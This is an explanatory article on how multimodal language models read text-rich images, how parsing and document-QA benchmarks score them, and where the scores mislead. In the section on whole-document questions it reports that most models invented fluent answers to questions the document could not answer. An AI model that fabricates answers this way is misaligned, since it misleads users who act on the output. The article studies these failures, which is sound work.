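# Where multimodal large language models fail on document, chart and formula images, and how far training on natural photographs explains it

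## How does a multimodal model read an image?

A multimodal large language model, or multimodal model for short, is a language model that takes images as well as text and replies in text. Many papers call it a vision-language model. A user can give the model a holiday photograph, a scanned invoice or a screenshot and ask a question about it. The assistants that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell all accept images.

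Multimodal models tend to do worse on text-rich images, whose content lies mainly in text, symbols or plotted marks. In *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) include charts, documents, diagrams, signs, labels and screenshots in this category, and attribute the poorer performance to a shortage of varied training examples. Whether they are right depends on how a model gets from pixels to words and on what developers reward at each stage of training.

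### From pixels to words

Most multimodal models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a small network called the connector converts those vectors into the format the language model accepts, and the language model writes the reply.

LLaVA-1.5 is a good example because its design is simple. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from an existing encoder and language model in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The model scales every image to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into non-overlapping square patches, each 14 pixels on a side. Since 336 / 14 = 24, there are 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. In general, an image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels on a side has N = HW / P² patches (*Delta-LLaVA*, 2025).

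Each patch starts as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, the red, green and blue values of its pixels. The encoder turns these into one vector per patch and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, each vector takes in information from the others, so the final vector for a patch of brown fur can reflect that the fur belongs to a dog's ear. The 576 output vectors are the visual tokens.

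Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represent each token as a vector. The connector, a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5, maps each visual token into the same vector space. The language model then processes visual tokens in the same way as text tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token".

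The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes

p(next token | visual tokens, question, answer so far)

for every token in its vocabulary, chooses one, adds it to the answer and repeats. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) has the same scheme in formal notation. Note what stands to the right of the bar. Suppose the model has written "Total: $4" while copying a receipt. The next digit depends on the visual tokens, but also on what the model learned from text about how totals usually go on. That expectation is the language prior, and it operates whatever the image shows. Yang and colleagues see a risk in the proportions here, since the language model is usually much larger than the encoder.

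Newer models can vary the number of visual tokens per image. The Qwen series replaced its fixed input size with one that follows the size of the image, starting with Qwen2-VL, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). The series merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token. By the counts in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, which uses 14-pixel patches, and 784 in Qwen3-VL, which uses 16-pixel patches. Users of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models can cap the number of tokens per image at one of five values between 70 and 1,120, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

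Each token has to summarise everything inside its tile. If an A4 page were shrunk to fit LLaVA-1.5's square input, each patch would contain about three lines of ordinary print. Larger tiles on larger images raise a similar problem for fine marks. In *ResVision* (2026), the AllSpark Team fed Qwen3.8's encoder pairs of striped tiles, 32 pixels wide, that were identical except that the light and dark stripes were swapped. With two full cycles of stripes per tile, the cosine distance between the vectors for the two patterns was 1.42 after the encoder's first step (0 means the same direction and 2 the opposite one). In the final visual tokens it was 0.07, so the language model received almost the same vector for both.

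### How developers train the parts

Training usually begins long before the three parts meet. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, on very many examples, and for vision encoders the most influential recipe is contrastive. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used it for OpenAI's CLIP, the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5. They collected 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied each one. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector per item. For a batch of N pairs, training computes the similarity sᵢⱼ between every image i and every caption j, which gives an N × N table whose diagonal holds the true pairs. The loss for image i is

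−log( exp(k·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k·sᵢⱼ) )

where k is a scale that the model also learns. The loss for each caption has the same form, running down the columns, and training minimises the average of the two. The number falls when an image lies close to its own caption and far from the rest. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so every image had 32,767 wrong captions to be told apart from.

Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but this learned too slowly, so they switched to the easier problem of predicting which text, as a whole, belongs to which image. Solving this problem doesn't always require reading the text in an image. If a photo of a receipt has the caption "receipt from our dinner in Lisbon", recognising a receipt will nearly always be enough to find the match. Reading the total doesn't help unless another receipt in the batch has a caption that depends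 on the total.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether CLIP and three related models need word order or image layout to match photographs to captions. When they shuffled the words of the captions, or cut each photograph into nine tiles and shuffled those, most models lost only a little accuracy. When the models had to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", several did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that contrastive training gives a model little incentive to learn order. They don't conclude that such training can't teach it, since the models improved significantly on these tests when they added scrambled captions to the training batches as wrong answers.

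Radford and colleagues found that CLIP does well at reading digitally rendered text, which is common in its training set. But on MNIST, a test of handwritten digit recognition, it reached 88% accuracy, less than a simple classifier working on raw pixels. They searched the training set and found almost no images that resembled MNIST's.

Other encoders learn from images alone, which is called self-supervised pretraining. One version, which *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) builds on, hides blocks of an image and trains the encoder so that a small second network can predict the vectors of the hidden blocks from the rest of the image. This training uses no captions, so nothing ties the encoder's vectors to language. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) compares two multimodal models that differ only in their encoder.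 One uses the self-supervised DINOv2, and the other uses SigLIP, a contrastive encoder like CLIP. Information about object categories became about 1.9% easier to recover after passing through the language model with SigLIP, and barely changed with DINOv2. The effect is small and concerns objects, not text.

Next, developers join the encoder to the language model. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues first froze both and trained only the connector on 558,000 captioned images, which took about six hours on eight graphics processors. They then trained the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of questions or requests paired with good answers. This stage, called instruction tuning, took about 20 hours. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes this two-stage routine as typical.

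Large developers use far more data, and they differ on whether to freeze the encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google DeepMind kept it frozen while pretraining the Gemma 4 models that have one. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team started from SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, and trained it further on images of varying size. The team then trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, including text-recognition examples, before training all three parts together on about a trillion. An encoder first trained on web images and captions can therefore change a good deal before the model is finished.

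Some recent models skip encoder pretraining. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trains its vision encoder from scratch by next-token prediction, according to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026). The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder and maps each patch of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model with a single matrix multiplication. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compares these designs by training every variant from scratch on the same data with the same total computation. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as a pretrained one. Models without an encoder did worse on visual questions, even when the language model was enlarged by as many parameters as the encoder would have had, and the remaining gap was widest on text recognition and charts.

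### Why a page differs from a photograph of a dog

Most of the failures that researchers study involve four types of text-rich image. A document page is a scan or rendering of text laid out in headings, columns and tables. A chart shows values by the position, length or colour of marks. A formula arranges mathematical symbols in two dimensions. Scene text is writing that appears in a photograph of the world, such as the words on a street sign or shop front.

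A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if it is blurred, shifted ten pixels to the left or missing a few whiskers. In charts, formulas and documents, equally small changes can alter the meaning. On a chart whose axis runs from 0 to 100 over 500 pixels, a bar that ends ten pixels higher shows a value two units greater. In a formula, only the vertical position of the 2 distinguishes the square x² from the label x₂, and losing a minus sign can reverse the result. On a page, a decimal point of two or three pixels separates 1.50 from 150, and omitting one "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract. Text on a page also has to be read in order, down one column before starting the next.

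Scene text falls between photographs and documents. Most of the picture is an ordinary photograph, and the surroundings help a model read the text. For example, a red octagon at a crossroads almost certainly reads STOP. The surroundings help much less with the telephone number on a van, which may be tiny, tilted or half in shadow.

In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured how much reading depends on the arrangement of an image. They compared how well a model predicted the same text when given the real image, the image cut into 32-pixel tiles and shuffled, or a plain grey rectangle. For a small language model attached to a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, shuffling document images raised the prediction error by 0.70 nats. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had found that similar shuffling of photographs had little effect, though they used a different task and older models. When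 Ge and colleagues tested the digits in answers about documents, the model got 62% right from the surrounding text alone, with the grey rectangle in place of the image, and 90% right with the real image.

The same language model without an encoder gained only two or three points from the image. Adding an untrained copy of the encoder did not help over a short run of 8 billion tokens. This seems to contradict Brown and colleagues, most likely because they trained for longer, with budgets equivalent to between 56 billion and more than a trillion tokens. Ge and colleagues also found that released encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B, gain nearly as much from a document's layout as recent models with encoders do.

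### Transcribing, parsing and answering questions

"Reading" an image can mean three tasks. Transcribing, also known as optical character recognition (OCR), turns the text in the image into characters. Parsing converts a whole page into structured text that keeps its tables, formulas and reading order. In question answering, the model gives one fact or conclusion and need not write out anything else.

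An invoice with items in the left column and prices in the right shows how transcribing, parsing and answering questions differ. A model could transcribe every character correctly but list all the items and then all the prices. It would have failed to parse the invoice, because its output doesn't show which price belongs to which item. Another model might correctly answer "What did the cable cost?" after misreading every other line. These terms are harder to apply to charts, since many print no values and the model has to estimate them from the marks. For formulas, transcribing and parsing are nearly the same task, because a string of symbols without its superscripts and fractions is not the formula.

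Developers treat the jobs separately. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team gathered one collection of images for text recognition and another for parsing. For the parsing collection, one model predicted the reading order and position of each region, and a second model recognised the contents. The team saved the results as HTML or Markdown, which can record where a table begins and ends. A third collection held questions about long documents, whose answers might depend on several pages or on both a chart and a paragraph. A wrong answer to such a question doesn't show whether the model misread a digit, took it from the wrong row, or read everything correctly and added it up wrong.

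## How is a model's reading measured, and what do the scores miss?

Transcribing, parsing and answering questions each have their own measures. Nearly all compare the model's output with a reference, the correct text or answer that the test's makers supply. They differ in what counts as a mistake and in how much each mistake affects the score.

### Characters and words

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. To compare pages of different lengths, researchers usually divide it by the length of the longer text, which gives the normalised edit distance:

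NED = edit distance / max(length of output, length of reference)

Many papers report 1 − NED, so that higher is better. Word error rate applies the same idea to whole words:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. WER can exceed 100%, for example when a model keeps repeating a line.

Edit distance measures how much text differs, which is often a poor guide to how much harm the difference does. Suppose a hospital letter of 500 words and 3,000 characters prescribes 2.5 mg of a drug, and a model transcribes this as 7.5 mg but gets everything else right. The transcript gives three times the prescribed dose, yet the NED is only about 0.03% and the WER is 0.2%. If another model copies every character correctly but moves a 300-character paragraph from the top of the page to the bottom, undoing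 the move can take up to 600 edits, which is an NED of 20%.

### Tables and formulas

For tables, the usual measure is tree-edit-distance-based similarity (TEDS), which Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, introduced. It treats a table as a tree. The table branches into a header and a body, these branch into rows, and the rows branch into cells. Inserting or deleting any of these nodes costs 1. Replacing one cell with another costs 1 if they span different numbers of rows or columns, and otherwise costs the normalised edit distance between their contents. For two trees A and B with |A| and |B| nodes,

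TEDS = 1 − (tree edit distance between A and B) / max(|A|, |B|)

A table with one header row, nine data rows and five columns has 63 nodes, made up of 50 cells, 10 rows, and one each for the table, header and body. Misreading 4200 as 4700 adds 0.25 to the edit distance, so TEDS is 99.6%. Blanking all five column headers adds 5, and TEDS is still 92.1%, although a reader could no longer tell what the numbers mean. Zhong and colleagues intended TEDS to give partial credit. When they altered about 10% of the characters in one table, TEDS was 93.2%, while an older measure that required exact matches fell to 19.1%.

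Formulas need a different approach because LaTeX, the typesetting language models usually write them in, has several spellings for the same printed result. *Image Over Text* (2024) gives the example of (x+y)+z=x+(y+z). A model wrote it with plain brackets and the reference used self-sizing ones, so the normalised edit distance was 0.571 even though the two look the same on the page. Another output misread a z as a 2 but scored better because it followed the reference's spelling.

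The paper's alternative, character detection matching (CDM), compares the printed formulas:

1. A program typesets both formulas with every symbol in its own colour, which reveals where each symbol is.
2. It pairs symbols across the two images, favouring pairs that are identical, close in position and close in order.
3. It discards pairs whose symbols differ or whose positions don't fit the rest, so that 2³ does not match 3².
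4. It counts the remaining pairs (TP), the unpaired symbols in the model's formula (FP) and the unpaired symbols in the reference (FN).

CDM = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If a model drops the minus sign from a 20-symbol formula, its CDM is still 38/39, or 0.974. *Image Over Text* therefore also reports the share of formulas with a CDM of exactly 1. The commercial tool Mathpix averaged 0.951 on 23,757 formulas but got only half of them entirely right. The share of perfect formulas can mislead too. On a smaller set, Mathpix got only 21% perfect, but a manual check found that many of the others lacked just a comma or full stop at the end.

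Recent benchmarks, including the multilingual *MORE* (2026), still use TEDS and CDM. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, which averages TEDS, CDM and 1 − NED into one overall score. Formulas therefore make up a third of the total, which is a poor weighting for parsing invoices.

### Answers, tolerances and rubrics

Question answering looks simpler to score, since an answer is either right or wrong. But values that have to be estimated from a chart are never exact, so chart tests often accept a numeric answer a if

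|a − r| ≤ ε·|r|

where r is the reference and ε is a fixed tolerance. Suppose ε is 5% and the axis runs from 0 to 100 over 500 pixels. A model can then misjudge the height of a bar at 98 by 24 pixels and still be right, but a bar at 2 allows an error of only half a pixel. And if the answer is the year 2015, a scorer that applies the rule to every number will accept anything from 1915 to 2115. For its Chartography test, the data company Surge AI had experts set an acceptable range for each question instead. On one growth chart, for example, the answer has to lie between 100 and 101 cm.

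Longer answers need a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that a good answer meets. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *GDP.pdf*, use rubrics for questions about professional documents, in a benchmark that also comes from Surge AI. If question i has Kᵢ criteria and gᵢⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, the rubric score for the question is

sᵢ = (1/Kᵢ) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ

The mean rubric score is the average of sᵢ over all questions, and the strict pass rate is the share of questions with sᵢ = 1. The two can differ widely. In one Surge AI ranking, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met 76.8% of the criteria but passed only 25% of questions. A model that met each criterion independently with a probability of 0.768 would pass about 27% of questions with five criteria, so a gap this large isn't necessarily a sign of anything unusual. The strict rate is more relevant to someone who will act on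 the answer without checking it.

Garre and colleagues have another language model grade each criterion separately, without showing it the document or the reference answer. This keeps the grading task simple, but an invented claim lowers the score only if a criterion covers it.

### Where the pages and questions come from

When a benchmark is built from real pages, a model often drafts the labels and people correct them, and the draft can leave traces. *Image Over Text* found this in a set of formula screenshots that Mathpix had labelled before people corrected them. BLEU, which measures overlapping text, put Mathpix well ahead of its rival UniMERNet on these screenshots (0.82 to 0.62), but CDM, which ignores differences in how the LaTeX is written, put UniMERNet slightly ahead.

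Other benchmarks have a model write pass-or-fail tests for each page, such as whether a certain sentence appears in the tested model's output. Afolabi and Lee (2026), in *RankShift*, point out that the model writing the tests can only cover text it could read, so the hardest pages get fewer and easier tests.

Scores also depend on which pages a benchmark includes. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ParseBench* that business documents make up only 6% of OmniDocBench, probably the most widely used parsing benchmark, and that 62% of it is in Chinese. Public pages may also end up in training data. The company Mercor extended CharXiv, a test on charts from scientific papers, and kept the new version private. Four models that score between 92% and 95% on the public version score about 83% on Mercor's. Training on the public questions could explain the drop, but so could harder new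 questions.

A second method is to generate pages from source code, so that the correct transcription is known. For PureDocBench, language models wrote the pages in HTML, people rejected broken or repetitive ones, and a browser turned the rest into images. These new pages are unlikely to be in any model's training data, but invoices and medical records written by a language model are probably tidier than real ones. Zhong and colleagues instead took 568,000 tables from published articles whose publishers had supplied the source. They removed tables containing mathematics or cells that spanned more than ten rows or columns, so the test leaves out some of the hardest tables.

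Expert questions come closest to what people want from these models. Each contributor to GDP.pdf submitted a question and a document from their own job, and the team rejected questions that a model could answer without the document. Such questions are expensive, and GDP.pdf has only 100. For a pass rate near 30%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of up to 4.6 points, which is larger than the gap between many models ranked next to each other. The questions also require professional knowledge, and Garre and colleagues could not cleanly classify most failures as errors of perception or reasoning.

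### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Benchmark makers often screen questions for difficulty. Garre and colleagues gave each candidate question to several leading models and kept it only if at least two made a serious error, such as a wrong final answer or an invented claim. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the top model on a recent leaderboard for Surge AI's *GDP.pdf*, passes 35% of the questions.

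The best models fail two thirds of the benchmark's questions, but those questions were kept because screening models had failed them. The scores therefore show that the failures exist, not how common they are in ordinary use. Suppose experts write 2,000 questions and keep only the 100 that the screening models fail. The failure rate on the original questions is 5%. If the experts had written 200 questions and the models had failed 100, the rate would be 50%, yet the benchmark would be the same size and the scores might be just as low. Readers need the number of discarded questions to tell these cases apart. Garre and colleagues acknowledge that their pass rates measure performance on adversarially selected tasks, "not on professional document work at large".

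Screening can distort rankings too. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why it works against the models that do the screening. Suppose four models vote and a question stays if fewer than two solve it. When exactly one of the other three has solved a question, it goes if the fourth model solves it and stays if the fourth fails. Every question that stays because of a model's vote is therefore one that the model got wrong.

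Li proves that a model's vote in screening can't raise its own score if the benchmark scores the same answers used for screening. On a coding benchmark, the penalty for taking part in screening also appeared in the same models' new answers to a differently worded prompt. Garre and colleagues used a pool of models so that the questions wouldn't depend on one model family's weaknesses. This spreads the penalty but doesn't remove it, and part of the lead of models released since then may come from not having taken part.

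### Scoring for software agents

A program that uses a table to approve an insurance claim might not detect that the headers are missing, as a person would. Zhang and colleagues designed ParseBench for AI agents, which act on parsed documents with little human checking. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells a parser called LlamaParse.

Their main complaint about TEDS is that it punishes the wrong things. In the 63-node table above, swapping two columns can reduce TEDS to as little as 68%, although every value keeps its header, while blanking all the headers leaves it at 92%. ParseBench treats each row as a record, a set of values labelled by their column headers. It matches the model's records to the reference records and computes, for each pair,

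similarity = (headers under which both records have the same value) / (headers that appear in either record)

It then adds up the similarities and divides by the number of records in whichever table has more. With this measure, the swapped columns score 100%, the misread 4200 scores 97.8% and the blanked headers score zero. The final table score averages this with an older grid-based measure, so a table without headers still gets some credit.

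For charts, the parser has to produce a table of the plotted values. The scorer searches the table for up to ten known data points and checks that each value has the right labels. Printed values must match exactly, and estimated ones may be off by up to 1% by default. For running text, ParseBench applies pass-or-fail rules for errors such as missing sentences, invented sentences and wrong reading order. It also checks formatting that carries meaning, such as the line through an old price, because without that line an agent could treat both the old and new prices as valid.

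A pass rate can still hide a serious error like the wrong dose in the hospital letter, which may break only a few of several hundred rules. LlamaIndex tried to fix this in the next version, *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team first required that a critical error, meaning one that could mislead a reader, lower the score by at least 10 points out of 100 on a page of any length, and that a harmless difference in format not lower it at all. They then planted errors in correct outputs, checked whether the score fell by the right amount, and had coding agents revise the scoring program where it didn't. The final score is the lower of a content score and a cap that drops with each serious error. On one page where a parser invented a whole table of percentages, the output scored 98.6 for faithfulness to the text on ParseBench and 58.7 on ParseBench-2.

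The new scorer also ignored all the harmless table variations that Doulcet and colleagues tested. But they had tuned the scorer on those same tests, which can easily miss a variation. Reducto, a competitor, found that ParseBench-2 gave zero to one parse of a regression table. The parse contained every coefficient and standard error, but it put each standard error in the same cell as its coefficient instead of in the row below.

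### Do the rankings hold up?

In *Introducing BenchBench*, a study of benchmarks, Reducto ran eight parsers on up to 500 pages from each of twelve public benchmarks, then again on the same pages tilted by 2 to 4 degrees, as a photocopier might leave them. The median score fell by only 2.2% in relative terms, but seven of the eight parsers changed places in the overall ranking, and first place changed on six of the twelve benchmarks. On nine benchmarks, the gap between first and second place had been smaller than the typical loss from tilting.

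Reducto also graded the outputs with its own judge, a language model that sees the page and all eight outputs but not who made them. With this judge, first place changed on only two benchmarks, although the median score fell further, by 4.0%. In a separate study, the judge agreed with people on 84% of the comparisons in which both picked a winner. But Reducto's parser wins most comparisons under this judge, as the company admits. When the judge's model was replaced with Gemini 4 Argon, the winner stayed the same in only 15 of 24 cases.

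LlamaParse, similarly, comes first on both versions of ParseBench. Extend, a third company that sells parsers, says its own systems are among the strongest on its benchmark, *RealDocBench* (2026). All three companies have released their data and code, so others can check the scores. It is harder to check whether the choice of pages or the definition of an error suits the company's product.

Afolabi and Lee, who work for none of these companies, found similar instability without changing the pages. They scored 16 models' OmniDocBench outputs against JSON and Markdown versions of the same answer key. When the scorer compared the text block by block, an average of 32% of model pairs swapped order. Changing both the format and the matching method moved GLM-OCR from second place to thirteenth and RolmOCR from fourteenth to fifth. When the scorer compared each page as one long string, switching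 the format reversed only 10% of pairs.

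## Where do models go wrong on document pages?

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, the PureDocBench paper, prints more than two dozen wrong outputs next to the corresponding pages, so readers can see the mistakes behind the scores.

### Missing and altered text

Some errors are omissions. On a panel of environmental, social and governance scores, the parser Logics-Parsing-v2 left out the label "Social" and its 25% weighting, but kept the other labels and all three scores. On a medical bill, HunyuanOCR left out the $3,845.00 in the total row and widened the cell before it, so the row still spans the whole table.

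Models can also omit larger pieces of a page. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for French PDF-to-Markdown Conversion* (2026) audits individual failures and describes multi-column pages where the model transcribed only the title, skipped a paragraph or returned a blank page. It attributes at least one failure elsewhere in the test to a mistake in the reference text.

Wrong digits are harder to spot because the result usually looks plausible. GLM-OCR copied the total on a shipping document as USD 420,370.00 instead of 426,370.00, although it correctly copied the same amount written out in words. In other PureDocBench outputs, a timeout of 30,000 milliseconds became 300,000 and a museum's conversion rate of 26% became 20%. All of these errors occurred on clean images, without blur or shadow.

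Models also add text. *MDPBench* (2026), a test of parsing in many languages, lists invented and repeated output among the main weaknesses of current parsers. Doulcet and colleagues included blank public forms in ParseBench-2 partly to check whether parsers fill in the empty fields.

### Right characters, wrong place

Models are especially prone to placement errors in tables with merged or stacked headers. Suppose "2025" spans two columns, Budget and Actual, and "2026" spans two more with the same names. To find the budget for 2026, a model has to work out where the "2025" cell ends. If it gets this wrong, it will return a real number from the wrong column.

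Garre and colleagues found that the most common error on GDP.pdf was reading the wrong cell, row or column, mostly in tables of this kind. On a question about how the cost of a benefits plan changes when an employee adds a dependent, one model used the wrong band for length of service, and another found the right band but reported figures that don't appear in it. Surge AI also describes a model that took the wrong row from a chart of drug interactions.

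Models make the same mistake outside tables. On a clean PureDocBench page of skill ratings, a model gave "Prototyping" a score of 90 instead of 92. The 90 belonged to the neighbouring card for "Visual Design".

Studies disagree about how far tables lag behind ordinary text. *MORE* identifies tables as the main obstacle, because the parser dots.ocr scored 94 for text and 97 for reading order on its pages but only 40 for tables. On PureDocBench's clean pages, the same parser scores about 80 for tables, and the strongest models score higher on tables than on text.

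The choice of tables probably explains much of the difference. PureDocBench's generated tables are likely to be tidier than those in books. *Dr. DocBench* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 4,514 book pages on which three strong parsers had disagreed, and the best table score there was 56.

Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the books varied widely by subject, from 96 on its three best (biography, young adult fiction and drama) to 35 on its three worst (reference, design and medicine). Plain prose runs down the page in one direction, whereas reference books and design manuals have dense layouts, specialised notation and lists that continue over several pages.

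The other common placement error is reading text in the wrong order. A model that reads straight across a two-column contract will join the first half of one clause to the second half of another. Models can also read the columns in the wrong order. According to *MDPBench*, the parsers PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and dots.ocr often read multi-column Arabic pages from left to right, so they begin with the column that should come last.

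PureDocBench scores reading order separately from its overall score. GLM-5.3-Flash, the best model overall, scores only 60 out of 100 on reading order, and a parser called TeleOCR scores highest with 75. The measure may be a little harsh, since a sidebar can sensibly come before or after the main text.

### Clean, degraded and photographed copies

Each of PureDocBench's 1,475 pages comes in three versions. The clean version is the page as the browser rendered it. For the digital version, a program simulated one of ten kinds of degradation, such as yellowed paper, repeated photocopying, heavy compression or uneven lighting. For the real version, the team photographed printouts, photocopies and screens with phones, or took screenshots and compressed them as social media apps do.

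The PureDocBench team tested 58 models released up to September 2026. The table below gives overall scores out of 100.

| Model | Clean | Digital | Real | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| TeleOCR | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.0 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 77.1 |
| Average of all 58 models | 68.8 | 65.5 | 57.2 | 63.8 |

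On average, models scored 3.3 points lower on pages with digitally simulated wear than on clean pages, and 11.6 points lower on photographs of real pages. TeleOCR led on clean pages but lost 18 points on the photographs, where Gemini 3.6 Flash came first. Claude Opus 5, unusually, lost more points on the simulated wear than on the photographs.

I think the first column matters most, though.

The average model scores 31 points below perfect on images with no defects, and only another 12 points lower on the photographs. Some of the 31-point gap may reflect harmless differences in formatting, but the lost totals and changed digits described above also account for part of it.

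The three versions share the same words and answer key, so a consistent gap between them has to come from the image. Comparing photographed receipts with digital reports can't establish this, because their content also differs. Matched versions also help explain single errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro read a revenue increase of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit dashboard, but got it right on the clean and real versions. GLM-OCR left the number 11 out of a row of counters on both the real and the clean version of another page, so the photograph can't be the cause. But one pair of outputs is weak evidence, since a model may make different mistakes when it reads the same image twice.

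Some of the photographs are unreadable for people too. Two annotators inspected the 492 pages most likely to lose detail when shrunk and found 83 real images whose text they could not reliably check, mostly recaptures of very long pages. Leaving out these 83 images raised the average score on real images by 2.3 points across the 51 rescored models, recovering about a fifth of the loss. No model moved more than two places in the ranking.

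Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, on pages that most developers already know. They recaptured all 1,355 pages of one version of OmniDocBench in five ways: scanned, bent or crumpled, photographed from a screen, badly lit, and photographed at an angle. They retook any unreadable photographs.

Many of the parsers scored lowest on angled photographs. GLM-OCR scored 92.7 on the scans and 85.4 on the angled photographs, and MinerU2.5-Pro fell from 92.1 to 81.3. GLM-OCR's table score dropped from 92 to 80, its reading-order error rose from 0.06 to 0.16, and its text error rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Parallel lines of text converge when photographed at an angle, which makes it harder to tell which words share a row. PP-StructureV3, an older tool that analyses the layout before reading the text, fell from 84.7 to 38.0. Gemini 3 Pro stayed between 88.9 and 89.5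 in all five conditions.

Cui and colleagues work at Baidu, whose PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 came first with 93.2. On PureDocBench it scores 64.5 on clean pages, which is below average, and 54.2 on real ones. Photography can't explain the gap between 93.2 and its score on clean pages. The model may suit the kinds of page in OmniDocBench, which has been public since 2024, better than it suits PureDocBench's invoices and dashboards. Cui and colleagues' scores are therefore good evidence of which distortions hurt accuracy, but a poor guide to how well a parser will read unfamiliar photographed pages.

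### Questions that depend on the whole document

Answering a professional's question about a document takes more than transcribing it. For GDP.pdf, Garre and colleagues gave seventeen models the original PDFs and no tools, and ran each of the 100 questions five times. As of July 2026, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, met every criterion 30.7% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.8%, and three models scored 2%.

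Scores have since risen slowly to 35%, which GPT-6.1 Sol reached on Surge AI's *GDP.pdf Leaderboard*. The top score in a separate run, Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, is 33.4%, from Gemini 4 Neon. All these scores are low partly because of the difficulty screening.

Strict scoring lowers models' scores further. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an example in which a model must identify the subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective-tissue disorders, that are associated with mutations in the TNXB gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash met ten of the eleven criteria but failed because it listed a related condition as a separate subtype.

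Garre and colleagues checked the failures they describe by hand against the source documents. Besides wrong table cells and misread charts, they found several other recurring types of failure.

**Footnotes.** One question asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. The table lists announcement dates, but a footnote changes Mastercard's date, which takes the company out of the first five. Most models ignored the footnote and returned a list in the wrong order.

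Another question concerns a highway collision with a recreational vehicle that someone lives in full-time. The models correctly identified the driver at fault and read the part of the policy that grants cover. But they did not go on to the exclusions, under which a vehicle used as a home doesn't count as an "uninsured motor vehicle", so they wrongly concluded that the policy would pay.

Long scanned files often contain amendments, and models quoted sections of a deed that an amendment had already replaced. Because the quotations are accurate, the error is hard to catch without reading the rest of the file.

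Models can read a label out of context. In one property valuation, three comparable sales are marked "PENDING" in the registration date column, and the estimate already uses their sale prices. Every model in the initial round treated the label as a reason to doubt those prices.

**Drawings.** Floor plans require a model to match small symbols to a legend and keep count across pages. Models reported light fixtures in rooms that had none and missed fixtures that were there. They also miscounted windows, because they didn't connect the schedule of window types on one page with the plan on the next.

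Some questions have no answer in the document, because the value is redacted or was never reported. A model passes only if its response points this out, but most models invented a fluent answer.

Models can answer from general knowledge even when the document contradicts it. When asked how to drill a particular titanium alloy, every model followed usual machining practice and recommended brad-point bits, which the attached instructions advise against.

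The analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how many failures belong to each type. It does show that length matters less than one might expect. Several of the hardest questions were a single line about one table or figure.

### Errors of sight and errors of logic

One way to sort these mistakes is by whether the model would still make them with a perfect transcript. A transcript would prevent changed digits and missing paragraphs, so these are errors of perception. Most mistakes with drawings and photographs are also errors of perception, even though a transcript can't replace those images. Surge AI describes an insurance claim in which models placed a house inside a hailstorm's path although the map showed it outside, and missed hail damage visible in the photographs.

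A model that ignores an exclusion would usually still ignore it even with a perfect transcript of the page. In the collision question, the models read the policy's main promise correctly but didn't look for the clause that limits it. Quoting a section of a deed that has been replaced and inventing a figure that the document never reports are also errors of logic, which a language model could make when working from typed text.

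Errors with tables and reading order fall between errors of perception and errors of understanding, but are closer to perception. The missing information is usually a word's position or a header's extent, both of which are visible on the page. An HTML transcript can record that a header covers two columns, which a plain string of words can't. But a model that chooses the wrong band for an employee's length of service could have misunderstood the question.

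The distinction limits how much training on natural photographs can explain. A vision encoder trained on more pages might get better at finding the edge of a merged header or the gap between columns, but it is hard to see how that would teach a model that exclusions override the opening promise of an insurance policy.

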